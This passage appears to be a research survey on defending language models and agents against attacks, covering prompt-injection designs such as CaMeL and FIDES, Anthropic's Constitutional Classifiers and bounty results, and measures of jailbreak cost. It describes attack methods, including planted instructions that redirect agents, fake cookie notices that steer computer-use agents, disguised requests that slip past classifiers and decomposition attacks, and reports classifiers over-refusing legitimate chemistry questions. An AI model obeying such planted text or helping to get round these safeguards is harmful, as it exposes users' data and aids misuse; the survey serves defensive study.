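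The defenses gave some protection, since the attacker trained without seeing the earlier rounds almost always lost when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. But the final-round attacker, with about a quarter of the defender's training, still won 42% of games against much deeper search. Tseng and colleagues think that a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. In their experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

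### Whether simple problems help

The four problems differ most in how the tester checks for a failure, and whether the defended system could do the same.

| Problem | Failure | How the tester checks | Same check during use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | The answer contains the word | Text search | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Injury | The new sentence injures a character | Two or three people label it | Too expensive for every sentence |
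| Bird or bicycle | A confident wrong label | Unanimous human judges | Too expensive for every picture |
| Go | A loss to a weak opponent | The rules of the game | Only after the game |

Rando and colleagues want more research on formal problems of this general kind. The title of their 2026 paper says that adversarial research on language models "is not making any progress", whereas a 2025 version said only that the problems were getting harder to solve and evaluate. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones, but they count this as progress on average behavior, since most models still give harmful answers under a good enough attack.

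They see two good reasons to do such research and ask researchers to state in each paper which one applies. The first is to expose a real vulnerability, which can be worthwhile even if nobody can define the harm precisely. The second is to understand how attacks and defenses work, which they think requires problems that let researchers compare methods and build on earlier results.

Schwinn and colleagues reach a similar view because automated jailbreaks are too weak to test a model reliably. They suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives one particular hidden input. The tester then knows that a successful attack exists, so an attack method that finds nothing has failed. They also propose simpler test sets, such as requests to use slurs, where a program can detect the slurs in the output without a judge model.

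An exact failure also gives the attacker something definite to search for. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) describes attacks on models that predict the next move in a board game, where the aim is to make the model play an illegal move. After the moves a₁, …, a_k, one attacker chooses the legal move a that maximizes

f(a) = max M(b | a₁, …, a_k, a), taken over all illegal replies b

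where M is the probability that the model gives to reply b. No comparable formula exists for "harmful", so attacks on chatbots have to aim at a substitute, such as an answer that begins by agreeing to help.

The injury project supports using exactly defined failures as test problems. Its researchers paid for many thousands of human labels and still could not tell whether adversarial training itself had failed or they had done it badly, so they chose tasks that a program could check. Kim and colleagues used a single forbidden word and three small models, and could identify exactly which stage of each defense had failed.

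Schwinn and colleagues also set out the opposing case, that researchers should study real systems directly. A company protects a chatbot with input filters, output filters and monitoring of its users, so researchers may learn little about the whole system by testing one model in isolation. People studying real chatbots discovered that slight rewording, such as a change of tense, defeated most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. The meaning of text also allows defenses that image classifiers never had. Classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs have given strong results, and a researcher who worked only on small changes to pictures would not have thought of them.

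The Purple Problem supports both sides. Its results anticipated those of Nasr and colleagues, who broke more realistic defenses of the same kinds the next year. But using the word "purple" as the failure did not show how hard it is to define harm, and the defense that solves the problem completely, searching outputs for that word, has no equivalent for weapons or fraud.

A defense that fails on a simple problem will also fail on a harder one when the harder problem includes the simpler one, as unlimited changes to a picture include small ones. But a chatbot can be safe and still say "purple", so Kim and colleagues' result is only an analogy. It may exaggerate the danger, because their attacker had to obtain one word, while somebody who wants to build a weapon needs a long and correct answer.

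Critics also warn that better models will soon make work on simple problems obsolete. This may be true of the injury classifier, which had only 304 million parameters and often failed because it did not understand the text. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger model to do much better, but not to be free of failures. The attacks on KataGo are strong evidence against relying on capability alone, since it was already superhuman at Go when they began. However, KataGo learned mostly by playing itself, which may leave gaps that a model trained on human writing would not have.

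The criticism that simple problems delay real security applies best to the bird-or-bicycle contest. Its organizers held back the unrestricted attacks until an entry had withstood the fixed ones, and by then the project was near its end. They could have let people attack the early entries immediately, since a broken defense would also have been a useful result. The criticism is hard to apply to the Purple Problem, because its models were small and its failures took no effort to grade. A developer could run the same kind of test on a new training method before spending money on human red-teamers, provided that the attacks adapt to the method and nobody takes a good score as evidence that the model is safe.

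## Systems that stay secure when the model is fooled

The prompt-injection defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke all depended on how a language model or classifier reacts to planted text. Another approach is to assume that planted text will fool the model, and to design the surrounding software so that certain harmful actions remain impossible.

### A fixed plan and labeled data

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never sees emails, web pages or other untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its results in variables, which the privileged model can pass on without reading.

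This stops planted text from adding an action, but not from corrupting the data that an action uses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Somebody who can edit the notes may add text that makes the quarantined model return a stranger's address. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the stranger.

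The example comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL to fix this flaw. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. It would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
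2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. To extract the name and address, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of a set type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their labels, so the address carries a label saying that it came from the notes.
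5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

If the notes also contain an instruction to email all the user's files to the stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. The forged address still reaches the last step, but the policy might allow the assistant to send a document only to addresses the user already trusts or to people who already have permission to read it. The stranger fits neither category, so the system would block the email or ask the user to approve it.

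However, the policy can't distinguish a forged address from a real one. If Bob is a new contact, his real address also comes from the notes, so the system will stop to ask about that too.

The labels can prevent leaks even when nobody is attacking. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then anything based on both x and y has the readers

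R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant that answers Alex's email. Priya has emailed Alex sales figures that Marco isn't allowed to see yet, and Marco has emailed Alex too. After the assistant has read both emails, anything it writes can be read only by people allowed to read both, which is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. It therefore can't reply to Marco without asking Alex.

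### The guarantee and its assumptions

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, state the guarantee in two parts. The agent makes only the tool calls that its plan provides for, and the system enforces the policy on every call. Planted text can influence which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one.

This holds for any planted text, however the attacker words it, whereas the certificates for language-model inputs cover only limited changes. It also holds if the attacker knows the whole design. But it depends on several assumptions:

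- **The user's request is honest.** Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that an attacker may trick a user into submitting a malicious request, which the privileged model would trust.
- **The policies are correct.** A policy that lets the assistant email anyone would let the document go to the stranger.
- **The labels are correct.** If the system labels the notes as trusted, the forged address passes the check.
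- **The code is correct.** This includes the interpreter and the tools.

The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as a privileged model that misunderstands the request and writes a bad plan.

Its protection of private data has gaps too. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can stop private data from flowing directly to a public place, but their proof doesn't rule out leaks through the agent's choice of actions. For example, if an agent visits a web page only when a medical test is positive, the page's owner can learn the result from the visit. To block all such leaks, FIDES would have to forbid almost any public action after the agent reads something private, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

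*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds a similar gap in CaMeL. A program may change a variable only if a secret condition is true. When the condition is false, the program skips that step and the variable is not labeled secret, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. Tallam and Miller add that the number of times a loop runs, error messages and timing can also reveal secrets.

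Adaptive tests of such systems are still scarce. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while an output check written in ordinary code allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one system that checks an agent's actions from outside the model. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before they were adapted and 2.6% after, but these results are preliminary. CaMeL has not yet been tested this way, and its best-known scores come from AgentDojo's fixed attacks, so the case for it rests mainly on its design.

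### Tasks completed and cost

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared an undefended agent with published results for CaMeL. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to 0%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 83.0% to 53.6%. Under attack, it completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent (54.5% against 50.0%). CaMeL's designers report that it uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

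Other reported completion rates for CaMeL vary widely. Tallam and Miller cite 67% from the CaMeL paper. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Some of these failures may come from the adaptation.

The results for FIDES help explain the loss. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right actions depend on what the agent reads, such as when a user asks it to do whatever is on a to-do list. The table shows how many tasks GPT-4o completed when it was not under attack.

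| Part of AgentDojo | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Task completion with FIDES dropped most in banking and Slack, where data-dependent tasks are common. Many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, and the policies block this because an attacker could have written the file. In the travel tasks, much of the drop came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, completed 68% of those tasks with FIDES.

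The policies were necessary for full security. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With them, none succeeded against either, after Costa and colleagues excluded a few cases that AgentDojo had scored wrongly or that the policies allowed.

FIDES can also handle some data-dependent tasks. The quarantined model can be limited to answering yes or no to a question such as "does this email ask for a meeting?", and the planner can act on the answer. An attacker may be able to change the answer, but can't fit an instruction into it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests.

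A planner that knows the policies in advance can also avoid some blocked actions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), such a planner completed more tasks and needed less human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same policies.

Newer tests suggest that these defenses can still severely reduce the number of tasks a system completes. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. CaMeL, with policies written by hand for the test, kept the attack success rate between 1% and 2% but completed only about 13% of the tasks.

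### Harms that remain

Even when a policy on an agent's actions is perfectly enforced, an attacker can still corrupt what the agent tells its user. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary. Tallam and Miller describe a document containing an instruction to forward a file to an outside address. If the instruction ends up in the summary, the user may follow it. FIDES normally exempts answers from its policies on the grounds that they have no consequences. This is reasonable if the main danger is an unauthorized payment, but not if someone will base an important decision on the answer.

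Combining secure agents can also create an insecure system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without extra policies. The first agent asked the second for data on job applicants, summarized it, and told the third to send the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary, and so in the request to the third agent. The third agent trusted that request, so it also emailed the data to an outside address.

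They fixed this by sending untrusted text between agents separately from the instructions. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. Almost all the benefit on this benchmark came from protecting the individual agents, but the database attack shows that this is not enough in general.

Policies also require actions with a clear meaning. A command to send an email includes a recipient that software can check, but a click at some point on a screen could log in, delete data or open a malicious website. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program in advance, with about 40 branches for what might appear on it. The adapted system kept up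 to 57% of the performance of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five attempts at each task, and 28% with one attempt. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

An attacker could still steer the agent into a harmful branch of its plan. Many plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Checking the screen against the page's code stopped some versions of the attack but not others. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting which operations the agent may perform on each website, but leaves open how to detect when a valid-looking request has a harmful effect.

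*INFUSE* (2026) found that CaMeL-style controls did not clearly reduce attack success against agents that run shell commands. That result applies only to the researchers' own adaptation of CaMeL, but it fits the same pattern, since a single shell tool can do almost anything.

Some rules also concern the order of several actions. For example, a company may want its security agent to disconnect a computer from the network only after a person approves. CaMeL checks its policies one call at a time, so Nikolaou and colleagues added a program that checks the whole plan before it runs. If some path through the plan breaks a rule, the program returns that path to the planner, which tries again.

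### Use in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. In the announcement's example, an agent reads a public bug report on GitHub that contains planted instructions to open a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. The agent may open the file, but everything it does afterwards counts as private, so the framework blocks the public comment or asks a person to approve it.

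Microsoft also describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, though only for selected tools.

Agent Framework treats data from a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label the tool, so an oversight can remove the protection without warning. The opposite default would be safer but would block more harmless actions. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the framework treats the rest of its run as untrusted unless the developer removes that text.

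Frequent requests for approval create another weakness. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the CaMeL paper, acknowledges that users have to write and maintain policies, and that people tire of approving actions. Willison worries that users who see too many requests will approve everything. If they do, the forged address in the first example would get through.

### Forbidden actions and forbidden knowledge

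These designs work because software can check whether an agent is about to email a stranger. It has no comparable check for harmful answers. As Rando and colleagues note, harmfulness has no formal definition. Labels that record where data came from don't help either, because a model can give dangerous instructions from what it learned in training, without reading any untrusted text.

CaMeL also bases its plan on the user's request. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so CaMeL would plan how to carry out the harmful request. A company can still limit what any user may do, for example by capping bank transfers. But if the harm comes from what the user learns, there may be no later action for the company to block.

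Such a user may not even need a jailbreak. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking questions, asks them separately, and combines the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested this by having a weak model split the task and combine a stronger model's answers. Compared with asking directly, this raised the rate of successful misuse modestly for cybersecurity questions and by more for biology. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the same idea to agents' actions, giving an agent the parts of a harmful task one at a time and clearing its memory in between.

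A filter that sees one question at a time can't stop a decomposition attack without also blocking people who ask the same questions for a good reason. A service could instead track what each user has learned. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that this works if the service can link all the requests in an attack, since it can then refuse to provide the last missing pieces.

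But an attacker can spread the questions over several accounts that the service can't connect. If harmless users also ask from new accounts that look the same, the service has to treat both groups alike. If it refuses a fifth of these questions at random, it turns away a fifth of the harmless users, while the attacker can open another account and ask again.

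## Preventing universal jailbreaks in one harm domain

For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic tries to prevent universal jailbreaks rather than block every harmful answer, because no exact check for harmful answers exists. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in one domain, such as biological weapons.

### Why developers narrowed the goal

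Preventing universal jailbreaks is hard even in a single harm domain. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop language models from helping with just one task, making a bomb. Human judges counted an answer as a failure only if it gave enough new technical detail to build a lethal device. Safety training, training on stored attacks and five existing classifiers each failed against at least one kind of attack. Wang and colleagues' own classifier, which read the request and the answer together, missed only one of 321 known jailbreaks, but that one worked consistently, so an attacker could reuse it to defeat the defense.

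Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, narrowed the goal further by considering how many answers an attacker needs. Their main worry is that a language model could raise a non-expert to the level of an expert. They argue that this requires a reliable model, because a non-expert can't check its answers. The model also has to give specific, correct answers to the great majority of questions that come up. A universal jailbreak provides all of this, while a trick that works on one question provides little of it.

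Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, gives a similar reason. After consulting biosecurity experts, the company concluded that AI would contribute to these weapons mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated questions. The safeguards do not aim to keep single, commonly available facts secret. Anthropic added in its announcement that the safeguards also do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks.

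### The assumption that a misuser needs many answers

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the argument with a process of N steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that a fully detailed answer gives the attacker a 95% chance of completing a step, and that an answer with half the detail gives a 50% chance. With the safeguards on, they suppose that the attacker gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest, which is roughly what their most successful tester achieved. The average chance of completing the whole process is then

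without safeguards: 0.95^N

with safeguards: (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5)^N = 0.77^N

For 50 steps, the safeguards reduce this chance from about 8% to about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues simulated the process and report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. For three steps, however, the chance falls only from 86% to 46%. Nearly all the modeled protection comes from the number of steps, so the argument fails if the attacker needs help with only a few of them. This could easily happen. Anthropic's report notes that these processes often have one or more bottleneck steps, and someone with relevant training might need the AI model only for those.

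The model also assumes that a failed step ends the attempt. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could recover from some errors by asking again. An attacker could also combine several jailbreaks that each work on a few questions, or use a decomposition attack, which may need no jailbreak.

There is little direct evidence on how much the answers help. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Every plan contained critical failures, which suggests that many good answers from that model would not have been enough for most novices. Anthropic says it remains very uncertain about the real risk, partly because experts disagree about how much depends on practical skill that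 nobody can learn from text.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's main safeguard against universal jailbreaks. They screen what the user sends and what the model writes. Sharma and colleagues built them as follows:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, it forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry.
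2. A language model without refusal training wrote questions and answers of every kind on the list.
3. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. They trained one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs, and added a large pool of ordinary harmless text to the training data.

At every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as the model writes it, but harmful information sometimes gets out before the system stops the answer. This happened in 1.17% of the 10,000 jailbreak attempts in one test.

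Including the permitted categories in the training data improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifiers then confused fewer harmless questions with harmful ones. Written rules also make the system quick to update, since a developer can add a category and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

### The bounty program

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it and told them how it was built, and 183 actively took part. A participant could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so they claim only "over 3,000".

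An automatic grader compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 jailbreak reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unprotected model's answers. One seemed to, but it had benefited from a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading. Some participants made the model write at great length, which raised the score without adding much useful information. Others reworded the questions until they sounded innocent. On a sample of the participants' prompts, even the model without refusal training gave an answer that counted as harmful only 16% of the time, probably because many prompts had lost their original meaning. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to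 0.5%.

The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then trained a cheaper pair of classifiers, for chemical weapons only, with a much longer list of permitted topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, reports an attack success rate of 86% for the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers, on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and compute costs rose by 23.7%.

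These figures describe the practical version, which had faced mainly automated tests when Anthropic published them. People had spent thousands of hours attacking a different system.

The rise in refusals was small on average but larger for some users. In everyday conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the mistakes were partly due to the classifiers' limited ability to interpret difficult chemistry.

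### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a version of the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 people who got past at least one question, and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four participants got past all eight, all of them after the fifth day.

Anthropic judged that one of the four participants had used a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's method borderline because they had to supply parts of one answer and change the method considerably for some questions. The other two got every question answered, but not with a single reusable method. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

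The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants found out immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test it by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them. But a real attacker can spend more than a week and has no reason to report a jailbreak that works.

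### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed a weakness in screening inputs and outputs separately. An attacker could scatter a request through a longer text so that the input classifier missed it, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which could not see the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the question as the model writes. It used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair.

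To reduce compute, they added a lightweight first screen that checks every conversation and sends about 10% of them to a stronger classifier. The screen can raise many false alarms because it only passes suspicious conversations on and does not refuse them. Together with newer models and other improvements, this made the system use 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone.

The final version uses a probe as its first screen. A probe is a simple formula applied to the activations, the numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes:

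z_t = w · ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high score z_t indicates harmful content. The system averages the score over recent tokens, so that one odd word does not set it off. If the average is high enough, the system also runs a full classifier and combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

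This combination did better on stored jailbreaks than either part alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores had less in common with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores had with each other, so one part can often catch what the other misses. When comparing combinations, they chose the weights using the test data, which may slightly exaggerate the benefit, though equal weights did nearly as well.

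In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the full classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computing and a refusal rate 87% below the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues also measured a system of the older design, which refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so most of that drop did not come from the new design. The two intermediate versions refused under 0.04%, slightly less than the final one.

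### How much a few discoveries can show

Cunningham and colleagues compare the versions by how often bounty participants found a "high-risk vulnerability". They define this as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last column of the table gives a 95% interval for the true rate, assuming discoveries are independent and equally likely with every query.

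| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final system's vulnerability rate looks almost four times lower than the oldest design's, but it is based on a single discovery. If the two were equally vulnerable, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 discoveries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that judging answers in context helps is stronger. The three versions that do this had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest design's rate. The data can't show which of the three is best.

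These intervals understate the true uncertainty because queries vary in effort, and one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea. The programs also differed, because Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria before testing the two-stage system.

The time needed to find a jailbreak is equally hard to interpret. Participants found four attacks on the oldest design that elicited answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. The only high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find.

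The results also depend on who is attacking. No participant in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions about as well as an unprotected model. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The system's five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries therefore reflect what the program's participants could do, and it was weaker against more capable attackers.

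### What counts as universal

To count as universal, a jailbreak has to get the model to answer enough questions in enough detail, and developers set both thresholds. Depending on those thresholds, the same test results can look like a complete success or a partial failure.

| Test | Threshold | Jailbreaks that met it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | All ten questions, half the detail | 0 |
| 2025 prototype | More than six of ten questions, half the detail | 9 |
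| 2025 prototype | More than five of ten questions, full detail | 0 |
| Final 2026 system | All eight questions, half the detail | 0 |
| Final 2026 system | More than five of eight questions, half the detail | 1 |

Anthropic's definitions do not always match its tests. In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic describes the most worrying jailbreaks as those that extract detailed and accurate information for the majority of questions in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues also define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions. Yet they report that nobody found one for the final system because nobody got it to answer all eight questions. If a majority of the questions and half the detail are enough, then the one vulnerability they found was a universal jailbreak.

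Whether half the detail is enough depends on which details are missing. An answer could meet most of the grader's criteria but omit the one step the attacker can't work out alone, or it could score poorly but include that step. Readers can judge this better if the developer publishes how many questions each jailbreak answered at each level of detail, as Sharma and colleagues did for the prototype.

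Attackers can also get further by combining jailbreaks. At full detail, the best single report on the prototype answered five of the ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues counted all of a participant's reports together, which is closer to what a real attacker would do, the best participant answered six.

### Whether jailbroken models lose ability

A jailbreak may get past the safeguards but impair the model too much for it to be useful. In 2025 Anthropic relied on this to some extent, reasoning that a jailbreak that greatly reduces a model's abilities is unlikely to help an attacker much. In an encouraging early test, Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. Other researchers had found in 2025 that the loss, which they called the jailbreak tax,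 ranged from almost nothing to over 90% depending on the attack.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested whether the loss persists in stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them questions from five benchmarks, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They measured

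relative loss = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it

Jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, by 33.1% on average. Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that disguise the request, which weaker models often failed to understand. The strongest attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

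These results are compatible with the earlier ones, which came mostly from weaker models and different attacks. The older view may also still be partly right. The average loss across models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, but 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling facts. In a preliminary experiment, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 on a longer agentic task by 40% on average.

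Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. Most of their 28 jailbreaks also do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Even so, their main recommendation seems right. A developer should not assume that jailbroken models are less dangerous without testing the particular model, attack and task. The capability lost to jailbreaking shrinks as models improve, so a safety argument that depends on that loss gets weaker too.

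### Layered safeguards and later breaks

Anthropic has always combined its classifiers with other defenses. Its 2025 plan included a permanent bounty program, a search for jailbreaks circulating on public forums and black markets, and slower checks of conversations after they ended. When somebody finds a jailbreak, the company uses a language model to write many similar attacks and trains the classifiers on them, aiming to fix the problem within days or weeks. This works best against close variants of the original attack. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some biology researchers, can apply for an exemption from the classifiers.

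By February 2026 Anthropic had given lower priority to checking finished conversations because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. This is a loss, since such checks are one of the few ways to detect jailbreaks that people find and keep secret.

Adding layers of safeguards helps most when they fail for unrelated reasons and the attacker can't defeat them one at a time. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-source pipeline of several safeguards stopped every standard attack on a set of clearly harmful requests, but that an attack built for the pipeline succeeded 71% of the time.

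Experts have also broken the safeguards that companies deploy. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and for the input classifier that protects OpenAI's GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues report that their strongest attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier in 92% to 100% of attempts when they tested it with 25 harmful biology questions on three protected models.

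Nobody has therefore met the absolute goal of eliminating universal jailbreaks. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that finding one now takes more skill and effort than it used to.

Meeting the goal may also fail to satisfy people outside the company. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, the company had to disable the models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a reported way of bypassing Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to the company, a demonstration of the method revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known. The company also said that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, and that perfect resistance is probably impossible at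 present. Willison noted that Anthropic classed the bypass as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

The safeguards had met the company's own goal. But the assumption that a misuser needs many answers is less likely to hold in cybersecurity than in biology, because one serious flaw in widely used software can be enough for an attack. A government could reasonably want protection against narrow jailbreaks in cybersecurity too.

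The models returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the already known technique in over 99% of cases. This figure does not cover adapted versions of the technique.

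## Measuring how much it costs to break a safeguard

By late 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Whether a safeguard can be broken therefore no longer separates strong safeguards from weak ones, so researchers have begun to ask how much time, skill or money it takes to break one.

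Security engineers call the effort needed to breach a system its work factor. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) give the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as much effort to break. The researchers argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too resource-intensive for realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

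### Expert hours

UK AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The earlier model took 10 minutes and the later one over 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Both jailbreaks reliably produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

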